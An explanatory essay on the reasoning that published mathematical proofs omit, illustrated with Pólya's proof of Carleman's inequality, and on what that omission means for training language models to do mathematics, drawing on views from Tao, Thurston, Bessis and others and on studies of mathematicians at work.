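# What written proofs leave out and what that means for training models to reason

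## What a proof records and what it omits

A mathematical proof is an argument that shows, from agreed assumptions, that a statement must be true. The proofs mathematicians publish seldom follow the route by which they found them. Authors leave out their failed attempts, the pictures they had in mind and their reasons for trying one thing before another. For a long time, these omissions concerned mainly teachers and philosophers. They became a practical concern for AI developers, who train language models, the programs behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, on large collections of text that include mathematical papers. If a proof contains only part of the reasoning that produced it, a model that learns from proofs may or may not acquire the rest.

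George Pólya's 1949 article "With, or Without, Motivation?" gives an example of how much a proof can leave out. Pólya, a Hungarian-born mathematician who wrote widely on how people solve problems, had found a very short proof of the theorem that the article discusses.

### A short proof of Carleman's inequality

Take an endless list of positive numbers a₁, a₂, a₃, … whose sum is finite. For each n, form the geometric mean of the first n numbers: multiply them together and take the nth root. Carleman's inequality states that all these geometric means together add up to less than e times the original sum, where e is the constant 2.718…:

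a₁ + (a₁a₂)^(1/2) + (a₁a₂a₃)^(1/3) + … < e (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …)

*Carleman's Inequality* (Johansson, Persson and Wedestig, 2003) traces the result to 1922, when the Swedish mathematician Torsten Carleman needed it for work on a special class of functions. Carleman treated it as a maximisation problem, which took some technical calculation, and also showed that the constant e cannot be replaced by a smaller one. Pólya's 1926 proof takes a few lines and uses one standard tool, the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means (AM–GM), by which the geometric mean of positive numbers never exceeds their ordinary average.

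The proof begins by choosing weights c₁, c₂, c₃, … such that c₁c₂…cₙ = (n+1)ⁿ for every n. Dividing each of these equations by the one before it gives cₙ = (n+1)ⁿ / n^(n−1), so the weights start 2, 4.5, 7.11. Then:

1. Multiply each aₖ by cₖ inside the root, and divide by the nth root of c₁c₂…cₙ to compensate. That root equals n+1, so (a₁…aₙ)^(1/n) = (c₁a₁ · … · cₙaₙ)^(1/n) / (n+1).
2. By AM–GM, the right-hand side is at most (c₁a₁ + … + cₙaₙ) / (n(n+1)).
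3. Add these bounds up over all n and collect everything that contains aₖ. The result is cₖaₖ times the sum 1/(k(k+1)) + 1/((k+1)(k+2)) + …. Because 1/(n(n+1)) = 1/n − 1/(n+1), neighbouring terms cancel and the sum comes to 1/k.
4. The total is therefore at most the sum of all the terms aₖcₖ/k. Since cₖ/k = (1 + 1/k)^k, which is less than e for every k, the inequality follows.

A reader who knows some algebra can confirm every line and still not know why anyone would think of (n+1)ⁿ. Surveys repeat the proof in this form. Johansson and colleagues introduce the weights with "We now choose" and go straight to the calculation.

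### Where the weights come from

The natural first attempt applies AM–GM without weights, bounding each geometric mean by the plain average (a₁ + … + aₙ)/n. Adding up these averages and collecting the terms in aₖ gives aₖ times 1/k + 1/(k+1) + 1/(k+2) + …. That sum grows without limit, so the attempt gives only an infinite upper bound for the left-hand side. In *The Cauchy Schwarz Master Class* (2004), a textbook, J. Michael Steele works through this failure in full before asking what caused it.

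The cause is that AM–GM is exact only when all the numbers are equal, and can be very loose when they are not. For 4 and 4, the geometric mean and the average are both 4. For 1 and 16, the geometric mean is still 4, but the average is 8.5. The first attempt applied AM–GM to numbers with a finite sum. Such numbers must shrink towards zero, so any long run of them contains very unequal terms, for which AM–GM gives a poor bound.

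This suggests multiplying each aₖ by an adjustable factor (Steele calls it a "fudge factor") so that the products are more nearly equal, then applying AM–GM to the products and dividing the factors out again. One can guess the factors by supposing that aₖ is close to 1/k. The theorem narrowly excludes aₖ = 1/k, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, while numbers that shrink slightly faster, such as 1/k^1.01, have a finite sum. When aₖ = 1/k, the products k·aₖ all equal 1, so factors of size k would make AM–GM exact. This case also explains the constant, because for large n the geometric mean of 1, 1/2, …, 1/n is about e/n, which is e times the last number in the list.

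So the weights should grow roughly like k, and weights of exactly k work. Johansson and colleagues give a proof with these weights, which the English mathematician G. H. Hardy credited to Konrad Knopp. The proof needs one extra estimate at the end. They observe that equality throughout would require aₖ to be a constant multiple of 1/k, which is impossible when the sum of the aₖ is finite.

Pólya chose his particular weights to make the arithmetic easy. If the weights are left undetermined, the calculation multiplies aₖ by cₖ times the sum of 1/(n(c₁…cₙ)^(1/n)) over all n ≥ k. The sum of 1/(n(n+1)) is one of the few infinite sums of this type with a simple value, and to obtain it one sets (c₁…cₙ)^(1/n) equal to n+1, the condition that seemed to come from nowhere. The resulting weights lie between 2k and ek, so they grow at the rate that the borderline case suggested.

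Pólya called a proof motivated if it explains why each step is taken as well as why it is valid. Such a proof differs from a record of how someone actually found the result. Steele invites readers to rediscover the argument, and his version contains one failed attempt, whereas the search in the 1920s may have involved many.

### Five kinds of omission

Published proofs tend to omit routine logical steps, failed attempts, reasons for choices, mental models, and judgements about what is worth proving.

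The short proof uses a routine step without stating it. Summing over n and then collecting the terms in aₖ reverses the order of an infinite double sum, which is safe here because every term is positive but can go wrong when some are negative. An author writing for mathematicians can leave this to the reader, but a formal proof, written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step, has to include it. Frieder, Bayer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Data for Mathematical Copilots* that side conditions that would count as trivial in a journal need as much care in a formal proof as everything else. Lean's main library even has a separate entry for a + b + (c + d) = a + c + (b + d). But Lean also has commands that search for routine arguments automatically, so a long calculation on paper can shrink to one line of code. Formalising Pólya's proof would justify reordering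 the double sum, but it would not explain the choice of weights.

Failed attempts are easy to write down; the one above took a short paragraph. Authors leave them out partly because journals have page limits, as Frieder and colleagues mention, and partly because mathematicians rework their proofs after finding them. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, compares this reworking to the way software engineers reorganise working code, and cites Richard Dedekind, who published four versions of one proof in the nineteenth century. *Mathematicians on Creativity* describes published proofs as having "the footsteps of discovery (invention) carefully erased". In the Carleman example, the failed attempt shows that AM–GM needs nearly equal terms, and without it readers cannot see what the weights are for. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2023) says more generally that trying to disprove a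 true statement, and examining why the attempts fail, is often a good way to find its proof. He also recalls spending a long time early in his career trying to prove something false.

A proof can also omit the reasons for its choices, such as why it uses weights and why it uses these particular ones. Avigad quotes Henri Poincaré, who said that most readers of a proof want to know why its steps "are linked together in one order rather than in another". Such reasons can usually be put into words. Frieder and colleagues show this with Cantor's theorem, which says that if a rule f assigns a subset of X to each element of a set X, it misses at least one subset. The standard proof simply presents a subset that f misses, the set of all x that do not belong to f(x). Their motivated version starts from an unknown subset, the elements with some property P, and asks what P must be for this subset to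 differ from f(y) for every y. The two sets have to disagree about at least one element. The only element at hand is y itself, and using it means that y must have P exactly when y is not in f(y). This proof is longer, but it shows the reader where the usual set comes from.

Mental models are the pictures and simplified cases that a person reasons with. Steele offers a true one for AM–GM: among all rectangles of a given area, the square has the shortest perimeter. The model that led to the weights is false, since it treats a list with a finite sum as though it were 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, whose sum is infinite. A valid proof cannot rest on a false assumption, so the finished text omits the case aₖ = 1/k even though it pointed to the answer. The model can be stated in a sentence, but it is harder to state how a person knows that this false case is helpful to imagine, or how far to trust it.

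Written proofs record even less of the judgement about what is worth proving. Neither the statement of Carleman's inequality nor its proof explains why anyone should care about it, or why it deserved a shorter proof when it already had a correct one. Gowers lists the assessments that research depends on: which statements are probably true, which will have easy proofs, and which would have interesting consequences. Frieder and colleagues face the same problem when they try to turn the working habits of topologists into training data. They write that deciding which applications of a new technique matter takes "sophisticated intuition and a global vision". They suggest recording these decisions as a list of pairs, each matching a technique with a good application, but such a list would omit the experts' reasons.

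### Tacit knowledge

Part of the difficulty is tacit knowledge, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for what a person can do or recognise but has not stated, and perhaps cannot state, in words. Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but would struggle to describe the features they go by. Polanyi's *Problem Solving* (1957) divides solving a problem into a stage of perplexity and a later stage of acting and perceiving that dispels it. A published proof is normally written after the perplexity has gone.

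Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, apply Polanyi's idea to mathematics and describe mathematical writing as, in part, "the residue of understanding". They add that writing is also one way mathematicians come to understand, because they clarify their definitions and notice new questions as they write.

The definition of tacit knowledge covers two different cases. Some knowledge is unstated only because nobody took the trouble to write it down. This includes routine steps, failed attempts and most reasons for choices, which Pólya and Steele showed can be stated by writing them out. Other knowledge may be impossible to state, most likely judgement and the skilled use of mental models.

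Even a skill that readers exercise by eye can sometimes be described explicitly. Avigad discusses a proof in Euclid's *Elements* that the exterior angle of a triangle is larger than either of the opposite interior angles. One step relies only on the diagram, which shows one angle lying inside another. Readers of Euclid made such inferences for more than two thousand years. Avigad, Edward Dean and John Mumma, building on an observation by Kenneth Manders, later set out which inferences the practice allows. A reader may take from the diagram which side of a line a point lies on, but not exact lengths or angles.

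One success of that kind does not show that every skill has one. Steele describes another of Pólya's proofs, an elegant derivation of AM–GM itself from the inequality 1 + x ≤ e^x. Pólya said the proof came to him in a dream. Steele could supply a way that a reader might rediscover it, but even Pólya had little to report about how the idea arose.

### How a language model learns from text

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers train it in two broad stages.

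In the first stage, prediction, the training program feeds the model passages from a very large collection of text and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the word that actually came next more probable. This stage includes no separate instruction in what a proof is. In Pólya's short proof, the weights that come just after the word "choose" are hard to predict because the page contains none of the reasoning that leads to them. Correct prediction alone does not show whether the model reproduced the formula from other copies of the proof in its training text or did some of the omitted work in its internal calculations.

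The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and the training program changes the parameters to make answers like the highly rewarded ones more likely. This stage does not need human text to imitate. The model can try weights that fail, try others, and earn a reward when some work, even if no author ever wrote down how to find them.

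While working towards an answer, current models usually write text called a chain of thought. It can contain dead ends and changes of plan that a journal article would leave out. Developers can train a model with outcome supervision, which rewards only the final result, or with process supervision, which rewards or penalises the individual steps.

A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as a matching answer or a formal proof that the computer accepts. Suppose the task is to find the smallest constant for which Carleman's inequality holds. If a program only compares the model's answer with e, a model that guessed e earns as much as one that derived it. Requiring a complete proof in Lean means a guess is no longer enough, because the computer rejects any proof with a gap. But a correct proof earns the same reward whether the model reasoned its way to the weights or tried ten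 thousand formulas. Process supervision has a different problem, because somebody has to decide how to grade the first, failed attempt at Carleman's inequality, in which every step is valid but the conclusion is useless.

The text in the prediction stage includes much more than research papers. Frieder and colleagues note that it covers question-and-answer forums, blogs and teaching material, where people do explain why they tried something. They consider this a weak source to learn from because the mathematics varies in quality and is hard to check. Lectures and videos add more once someone transcribes them, and Gowers has recorded a series in which he narrates attempts at competition problems as they happen. But much of what mathematicians tell each other in conversation at conferences is never recorded.

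Carleman's inequality is unusual because the reasoning its proof omits has been in print since 1949, and a model may well have read it. Frieder and colleagues judge that most results in the literature lack a fully motivated proof. William Thurston made a related complaint on behalf of human readers in his essay on proof and progress. An abstract from the University of Cambridge extends the complaint to AI, describing the many definitions and lemmas that "appear to come out of nowhere" as a problem for systems that train on the literature.

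## Three views of what the omission means

Mathematicians broadly agree that published proofs leave out most of the search that led to them, but they disagree about what this means for AI. Some want people to record how they work so that models can learn from the records. Others expect models to do without such records, either by inferring the missing reasoning from text or by trying ideas until a checker accepts one. A third group sees human understanding as the purpose of mathematics and a proof as only one sign of it. These positions overlap, and Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, has given arguments for all three.

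### Recording how mathematicians work

In December 2024, Frieder and colleagues surveyed the datasets that developers used to train and test models on mathematics. The two most popular were GSM8K, with 8,500 arithmetic word problems, and MATH, with 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. Nearly all the datasets paired a question with its answer or a theorem with its proof. None described the steps in between, when a mathematician guesses at an intermediate result, looks for a counterexample or notices a similarity to another theorem.

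Frieder and colleagues propose turning research practice into data. They define a workflow as a sequence of small tasks, which may vary by subfield, that mathematicians often perform when they create new mathematics. The route to the weights for Carleman's inequality, from the failed first attempt to the borderline case, would be one such workflow. A model trained on many workflows might learn when adjustable factors are worth trying. Frieder and colleagues also want richer grading, because marking an attempt "wrong" doesn't show how it failed. GHOSTS, one of the few datasets they found with more detailed grading, has 15 labels for errors and warnings.

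They would use Pólya's motivated proofs to test models as well as train them. A developer would give a model an ordinary proof and ask for a motivated version. Few motivated versions are in print, so a model could rarely succeed by reciting one. Success would therefore be better evidence of reasoning than producing an ordinary proof.

Frieder and colleagues accept that finished results are suitable data for a system that only searches for proofs, but they argue that mathematics also involves other work, such as finding the definitions that make a theory clear. They also judged that fully automated systems, which would generate theorems and theories on their own, were "currently out of reach" and unlikely to appear without better data. That judgement now looks out of date, at least for theorems. Park (2026) recounts in *Automation Without Understanding* that in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved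 a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had stood for eighty years. In November a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous open problem about prime numbers. It is harder to say whether better records played a part. Tao (2026) notes in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that companies keep the inner workings of their models secret, and outsiders do not know everything those models trained on.

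Tao has made his own case for collecting failed attempts. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Terence Tao*, a 2025 interview, he said that mathematics lacks data on its "negative space", meaning reasonable conjectures that people soon recognised as wrong and then repaired. He said mathematicians do not record this process because it is embarrassing and "we only like to publish our wins". Such data would be more useful than a list of false statements, which a computer can generate by the million, because it would show which mistakes experts make, how they notice them and what they change next.

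One of Tao's own projects shows how much a record of this kind could include. After two months of work on a hard problem about a partial differential equation, which describes how a quantity such as heat changes over space and time, he and four colleagues thought they had solved it. While they were writing up the argument, one of them noticed that they had estimated 12 of the 13 terms in a formula and forgotten the last, which was worse than the other 12 together. Two years after they began, they found a different approach in which the troublesome terms never appeared. Tao says they would have given up by the second month if they had not believed they were nearly finished. A reader of the final proof doesn't need to know about the thirteenth term, but it explains why the team changed its method and why it kept going.

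The computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes the same loss in *Learning the Mathematical Process* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. He has sometimes spent weeks proving a theorem and written up only the last day's work. He points out that the internet has plenty of text and video on how to solve competition problems, whereas research papers contain little beyond theorems and proofs. He imagines fitting every mathematician with a camera to capture every conversation and page of notes, especially the ideas that fail. He thinks even that would probably not be enough, because most breakthroughs happen inside people's heads, and those who have them can rarely explain how.

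Fortnow's doubt limits what records could achieve, but the cameras would still capture much that papers omit. The volume of material would be another difficulty. The mathematician Eduardo Sontag argues that an archive of millions of correct statements and failed attempts would be almost useless to people unless they could see the ideas that organise it. A model could read far more of the archive than any person, but it would still need some way to tell an instructive failure from a careless one.

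Papers already record some of the difficulty by accident. Tao calls this "natural friction", and it includes apologetic remarks, unusually careful lemmas, and paragraphs that the author has clearly rewritten several times. It shows readers where to slow down, and Tao considers it one of the main ways a field passes on its tacit knowledge. He reproduces a page of a 1991 paper by the mathematician Jean Bourgain, covered in frustrated notes Tao made when he was young, and says he came to understand Bourgain's way of thinking by struggling through such texts. An AI tool that polishes a paper may remove this friction along with the typos. If models learn anything from the friction, heavily polished papers will also be worse training material.

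### Working it out without records

Fortnow remarks that mathematicians who cannot explain their ideas are "not unlike neural nets", and the comparison suggests an argument against relying on records. Graduate students never receive a full account of how their teachers think, but learn through years of practice and what Fortnow calls "endless failure". If people can learn a skill that nobody has fully described, perhaps a model can too. A commenter on his post asked what would prevent an AI from exploring false leads and dead ends for itself, as people do in their heads.

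A neural network, the kind of program behind a language model, can learn a skill that nobody has put into words. Park describes a small network that researchers trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round as they do on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour dial. When the researchers examined the network, they found that it had learned to treat addition as rotation round a circle instead of memorising the answers. On the clock, 9 is a turn of 270 degrees and 5 is a turn of 150. Together they make 420 degrees, a full circle plus 60, and 60 degrees is the position of 2. The network had recovered a piece of standard mathematics from examples alone. However, its task was tiny and every example had one exact answer, whereas the research literature offers much patchier evidence of the habits that produced it.

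Some developers now train models to reconstruct the reasoning behind a text, its latent thoughts, instead of leaving this to chance. Some of what a mathematician needs is also already in print under another name. David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, calls this unused value "the Overhang" in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026). He once solved a long-standing conjecture using a concept he believed was entirely new, then discovered that it was essentially equivalent to a construction in a distant branch of algebra. He thinks a good language model might have noticed the resemblance before he knew where his work was heading. He estimates that mathematicians typically read a few hundred articles in a career, out of millions. A model doesn't need an account of how mathematicians thought in order to connect two existing papers.

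The other route is for a model to practice against a checker. Bessis quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who calls mathematics "a closed system" with rules, like Go or chess, and expects AI to become much better at it than people, perhaps within ten years. A program can learn Go by playing against itself and adjusting according to which side wins. In mathematics, Lean can check the program's proofs, so the program can learn from its own failed attempts and doesn't need mathematicians to publish theirs.

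In the 2025 interview, Tao gave the example of a model that goes wrong at one step in ten. It would complete a 20-step proof without a mistake only about 12% of the time. If the proof checker Lean rejects each invalid step as soon as the model writes it, the model can retry that step, and it needs about 22 tries on average to finish all 20. But Lean also accepts valid steps that lead nowhere, such as applying AM–GM without weights to Carleman's inequality. To avoid those, mathematicians rely on what Tao calls a sense of smell. Most ways of transforming a problem make it harder, and an experienced person can often recognize these before doing the work.

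Tao said that it was not clear how an AI would acquire this sense for proofs, but that AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself, had developed one for board positions. It can rate a position as good for White but cannot explain the rating. Tao thought models might begin to compete with human mathematicians if they could judge in the same way whether splitting a problem in two had made it easier. AlphaZero is the best precedent for the idea that practice can produce tacit judgement, because it learned without human commentary.

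Many people thought the Riemann hypothesis was out of reach of such methods. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador recalls that in March 2026 Tao expected a problem of this kind to need a new type of mathematics, or a new connection between areas that nobody had linked. As far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new type of mathematics. Zador compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching much further ahead than a person can. He cautions that he is not a mathematician, and he generated his map of the proof automatically, so the comparison is best read as an outsider's impression.

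Bessis objects to the analogy with games. Go and chess are finite, and a theorem from 1913 guarantees that each has an optimal strategy. Mathematics has no final position, and mathematicians are still changing its concepts. Lean can check whether a theorem follows from a definition, but it cannot check whether the definition was a good one. In science, ideas can also be slow to test. The introduction to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Terence Tao* points out that a theory now regarded as better, such as Copernicus's model of planets circling the sun, may at first make worse predictions than its rival, and that confirmation can take decades or longer.

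Those who trust practice can answer this with a quotation that Bessis himself includes from Peter Scholze, a mathematician who cares above all about definitions. Scholze says that nobody can find the right definitions by pure thought, and that one has to find the problems where progress requires a new concept. If he is right, solving problems also tests concepts. A system that worked on thousands of problems would collect evidence about which definitions make later proofs shorter or easier, even though no checker grades a definition directly.

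### Understanding as a human capacity

William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal for his work in geometry and topology, wrote in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1993) that mathematicians' product is human understanding, not theorems. His example is the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a massive computer calculation in 1976, and the result was controversial. Thurston thought this was because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, which the calculation did not help them do, and that it had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was correct.

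Thurston also explains why papers transmit so little. A mathematician can often explain a new proof to another specialist in the same field in minutes. The same proof fills an hour-long talk, or a paper of 15 to 20 pages that takes a colleague hours or days to read. In conversation, people draw, gesture, make sound effects and ask about whatever they have missed. To write a paper, they translate their ideas into symbols and logic, which readers have to translate back. When Thurston read a paper in a field he knew, he looked for the thoughts between the lines and often felt that it would be easier to write out the formal part himself than to decipher it. In his experience, mathematical knowledge was held by a community of people and only supported by documents, and experts even knew which published theorems in their field were false.

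Thurston drew a warning from his own career. He first worked on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, somewhat like the pages of a book. He quickly proved a series of major theorems and published the most important ones. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the field because Thurston was "cleaning it out", and graduate students stopped choosing it. Thurston did not think the subject was exhausted, since many interesting and approachable questions remained.

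He also blamed the way he wrote his papers. They followed the usual formidable style and relied on background that few readers shared, so newcomers found the proofs very hard to learn. He had also assumed that people wanted answers, when they wanted to understand the subject for themselves and to have something left to prove. Although correct theorems were in print, much of the ability to use them had been lost. By the time he wrote his essay, he believed that few mathematicians understood anything close to what experts had known at the field's height.

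Thurston worked differently when he later studied three-dimensional spaces. He had conjectured that all such spaces are built from pieces with a certain geometric structure, and had proved this for a large class of them, but he concentrated on explaining the concepts instead of rushing out proofs. He sent notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, and tried to put his real thoughts into them. Readers still told him that a seminar might need three weeks to work out the details of one section. At a workshop in 1980 he found that he could explain some parts of the proof to topologists in two minutes but needed an hour for analysts, and that the reverse was true of other parts. Over time many people learned to work with the ideas, and some found new proofs of his theorem. Thurston concluded that they had needed his ways of thinking more than his proof. He also correctly predicted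 that a proof of the full conjecture would probably not extend his own argument. Grigori Perelman's proof, a decade later, used an equation that gradually smooths out a curved space.

This is one man's account of two fields that differed in many ways besides how he wrote about them, so it cannot show that his writing style drove people out of the first and drew them into the second. It does show that a field can gain theorems while losing people who understand them, which matters if AI starts producing theorems much faster than Thurston did.

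Bessis separates "official math", the system of axioms and deductions, from "secret math", the intuitions and mental techniques that people use to work with it. In one of his own papers, he says, the main theorem was easy to state and prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding the definitions that made it simple. Mathematicians nevertheless give jobs and prizes for theorems. Bessis thinks that rewarding theorems worked for centuries because people could rarely solve a big problem without inventing new concepts, so a solution was reliable evidence of new concepts. It is no longer reliable evidence if AI can solve the problem without producing a concept that anyone else can use.

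Bessis gives the example of Maryna Viazovska's work on how densely spheres can pack together in 8 and 24 dimensions, which won her a Fields Medal. Early in 2026 a company called Math Inc produced a machine-written formal version of it in Lean, about 200,000 lines long. Bessis reports that the people who maintain Mathlib, Lean's main library, were angry. Part of the quarrel was about credit, because they had been working on the same project for years, but they also could not build on the code. Mathlib consists of general definitions and lemmas that people can find, read and reuse, and the new proof had none. Bessis says such proofs are correct but not "accretive", meaning that they add nothing later work can draw on. In the same essay he imagined an AI company producing a 2,000,000-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The real Lean proof came seven months later and was 17 million lines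 long. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's reaction: "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, give the position a philosophical basis. For most of history, they argue, nobody could prove a theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true, and others could then share those ideas. A proof therefore gives each reader a reason to believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it. Ordinary proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes, so philosophers have usually explained their authority by saying that someone could in principle turn them into formal proofs, which treats the readable proof as an approximation of the formal one. De Toffoli and Duede think the large number of machine-written formal proofs should lead mathematicians to reconsider this view and treat intelligibility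 and shareability as part of what makes something a proof. Weatherall and Wolfson, in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, go further and argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to be valuable.

The headline overstates the point. The Riemann hypothesis is proved, and anyone with enough computing power can check the proof in Lean without taking Anthropic's word for it. But the check does not give them an idea to use on the next problem, and that is the loss De Toffoli and Duede have in mind.

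### Whether a prover can learn to explain

One reply is that a system able to find proofs may also learn to explain them. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) suggests that where an author now writes "the proof is left to the reader", a future paper could call on a language model for a justification that people can read and a computer can check. Bessis accepts this in principle. He sees nothing magical about the human brain and expects machines to eventually surpass people at every part of mathematics, including reorganising formal proofs into usable theory. He denies only that current systems can do this or that current trends lead straight there.

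In August 2026, Tao described AI exposition as mixed. The grammar and formatting are close to flawless, but the text often gives too much space to trivial steps and too little to the new idea, or even obscures it. He expects considerable improvement. He also wants authors to describe their false starts, but a model may go through thousands of failed attempts, more than any mathematician would, and include none of them in its output. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) reports his remark that mathematicians could let results speak for themselves until someone found a way "to automate outcomes without process".

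Better writing might still not be enough for those who share Thurston's view, because people don't gain an ability just by reading an explanation. Park argues that even if a hospital filmed every operation ever performed, nobody would attempt open-heart surgery after watching the films. This comparison fits recorded lectures better than it fits an AI tutor, which can answer questions and set exercises. Thurston thought conversation worked better than papers partly because it runs in both directions, and such a tutor has the same advantage. It could, in principle, give the topologist and the analyst different explanations of the same step.

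Someone would still have to understand the proof. Nine mathematicians published a companion paper to the machine's disproof of Erdős's conjecture, and Park notes that other mathematicians could build on the argument only after experts had discussed, simplified and improved it. Tao suggests that authors who cannot give a clear, expert-level talk on a result should not publish it, even if they have a formal proof.

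### Understanding as a set of abilities

These arguments could easily continue indefinitely over the word "understanding", but Avigad offers a way to make it testable. He proposes that understanding some mathematics means having certain abilities to reason with it. One can describe these abilities without deciding whether they belong to a student, an expert, an algorithm, a neural network or a whole community.

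One of his examples concerns sums of two squares. Both 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2² are sums of this kind, and so is their product, 65 = 4² + 7². The pattern always holds, and a line of school algebra proves it:

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Anyone can multiply out both sides and confirm that they match, but this doesn't show how someone would find the formula. The other proof uses complex numbers, which have the form a + bi with i² = −1. The norm of a + bi is a² + b², and the norm of a product equals the product of the norms. Taking norms of both sides of (a + bi)(c + di) = (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i therefore gives the formula.

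A reader who has only checked the algebra knows that the theorem is true, but one who has grasped the second proof can also recover the formula after forgetting it and find new ones. For example, replacing i with a square root of −2 gives (a² + 2b²)(c² + 2d²) = (ac − 2bd)² + 2(ad + bc)², which shows that the product of two numbers of the form a² + 2b² also has that form. On Avigad's account, the difference in understanding lies in these abilities. Buzzard says something similar in Fortune (2026), that to understand a thing is to make it fit in your brain so well that you could regenerate it from the idea.

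Each side in the debate can use this account. Avigad holds that understanding a proof includes seeing how someone could have discovered it. Frieder and colleagues propose a test that would measure this ability, in which a model is asked to motivate an ordinary proof. Avigad also describes two ways in which a machine might acquire such abilities. One relies on explicit algorithms, symbols and heuristics, which people could write down. The other relies on patterns that a neural network learns from experience and stores across many numbers, with no rule that anyone could read off. Thurston's foliations also fit the account, if one says that a community lost an ability while the theorems remained in its library.

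The account does not settle every disagreement. According to an essay in Boston Review, the philosophers now writing about mathematical understanding, including Avigad, each conceive of it differently. And someone who values mathematics for what it does to people will find no consolation in a computer having the relevant abilities.

### Where evidence could decide

No experiment can settle whether a theorem that nobody can explain is worth having. But the views also rest on claims about people and machines that could turn out to be false.

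The value of recording mathematicians at work depends largely on how much of their own thinking they can report. A team could easily write down something like Tao's missing thirteenth term. If close observation mostly turns up plans, mistakes and reasons of this sort, the records are worth collecting. But Fortnow suspects that the decisive steps come without warning and leave nothing to report, in which case even a complete set of recordings would miss them.

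A separate question is whether a model can learn anything from accounts of discovery that it could not learn from practice with the same amount of computing. To find out, researchers would have to train similar models with equal computing, give some of them these accounts and others only finished proofs and a checker, and then compare them on unfamiliar problems. Outsiders cannot answer the question from a new theorem proved by a company's model if they do not know what the model was trained on.

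Bessis and Hinton differ most sharply over whether an AI that becomes good at proving will also become good at the rest of mathematics. Bessis thinks AI may become supreme at solving problems long before it is adequate at building concepts. If he is right, machine proofs will keep accumulating, but mathematicians will find little in them to reuse. If he is wrong, mathematicians should begin to use definitions and methods that first appeared in machine proofs, and students who learn from a model's explanations should be able to solve problems the model never showed them.

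## What studies of mathematicians at work have found

Whether recording mathematicians at work is worthwhile depends on what the recordings would contain. Researchers in education, psychology and sociology have already done this on a small scale by asking mathematicians to think aloud, filming them at blackboards, tracking their eyes as they read and scanning their brains. Most of the tasks were far easier than research, but the results help to separate the parts of mathematical work that an observer can see from those known only from mathematicians' descriptions.

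### Solving problems in front of an observer

For *The cyclic nature of problem solving*, Carlson and Bloom (2005) watched 12 mathematicians think aloud as they worked on four problems. One problem starts with a square sheet of paper, white on the front and black on the back, with an area of 3 square inches. The solver folds one corner inwards along the diagonal until the visible surface is half black and half white, and has to say how far the corner then lies from the fold. The written solution is short. If the folded triangle has area T, the visible black area is T and the visible white area is 3 − 2T, because the fold removes one triangle of white and covers another. These are equal when T = 1. The area of a triangle of this shape is the square of the corner's distance from the fold, so the answer is 1 inch.

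Carlson and Bloom describe four phases in how mathematicians solved problems: making sense of the problem, planning, carrying out the plan and checking the result. When a check failed, the mathematicians went back to planning. While planning, they also went through a smaller cycle of guessing at an approach, imagining carrying it out and judging whether it would work. Because they could drop an idea before writing anything down, even a complete collection of their notes would miss some failed attempts.

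Thinking aloud captures more of these attempts, but only those a person can put into words while working. The problems also needed little advanced mathematics and had known answers. Participants didn't have to decide whether a question was worth asking, or whether to give up on it after a month.

Tabatabaeian, O'bi and colleagues (2025), in *An information-theoretic foreshadowing of mathematicians' sudden insights*, relied less on what people could say. They filmed six mathematicians with doctorates, each working alone at a board on two problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, which is so hard that the median competitor scores zero or one out of 120 in most years. The 12 sessions lasted just over four hours in total. One researcher noted each time a mathematician's attention moved from one equation or drawing to another, based on where they looked, pointed or wrote. Another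 noted every exclamation of sudden insight, such as "aha", and found 24.

The team then measured how predictable the shifts of attention were. They estimated the probability p of each shift from the mathematician's behaviour over the previous minute and calculated its surprisal, −log₂ p, which is higher for less likely shifts. One mathematician often looked from a line representing an interval to a nearby list of numbers, and these shifts had an average surprisal of 1.2. About thirty seconds before an insight, she turned from the line to a triangle on the far side of the board. That shift had a surprisal of 3.16, which corresponds to a probability of about 11%.

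Across all the sessions, behaviour started to become less predictable more than two minutes before an insight. Average surprisal was 1.23 just before an insight and 1.07 at times away from one. This small rise is equivalent to the probability of a typical shift falling from about 48% to 43%. When the team shuffled the order of the shifts at random, a rise this large appeared before the insights about 3% of the time.

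The result bears on Fortnow's suspicion that the decisive steps in mathematics come without warning. There was a warning in these sessions, although the mathematicians may not have noticed it, and it gave no hint of what the coming idea was. The cause of the change is also unclear. As Scientific American explains, a half-formed idea may have led people to connect distant parts of the board, or they may have looked for new connections out of frustration and found one that worked. Cristopher Moore, a physicist and mathematician who was not involved, told the magazine that he would like to see the method combined with detailed interviews about what the mathematicians were thinking.

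### Solving problems in public

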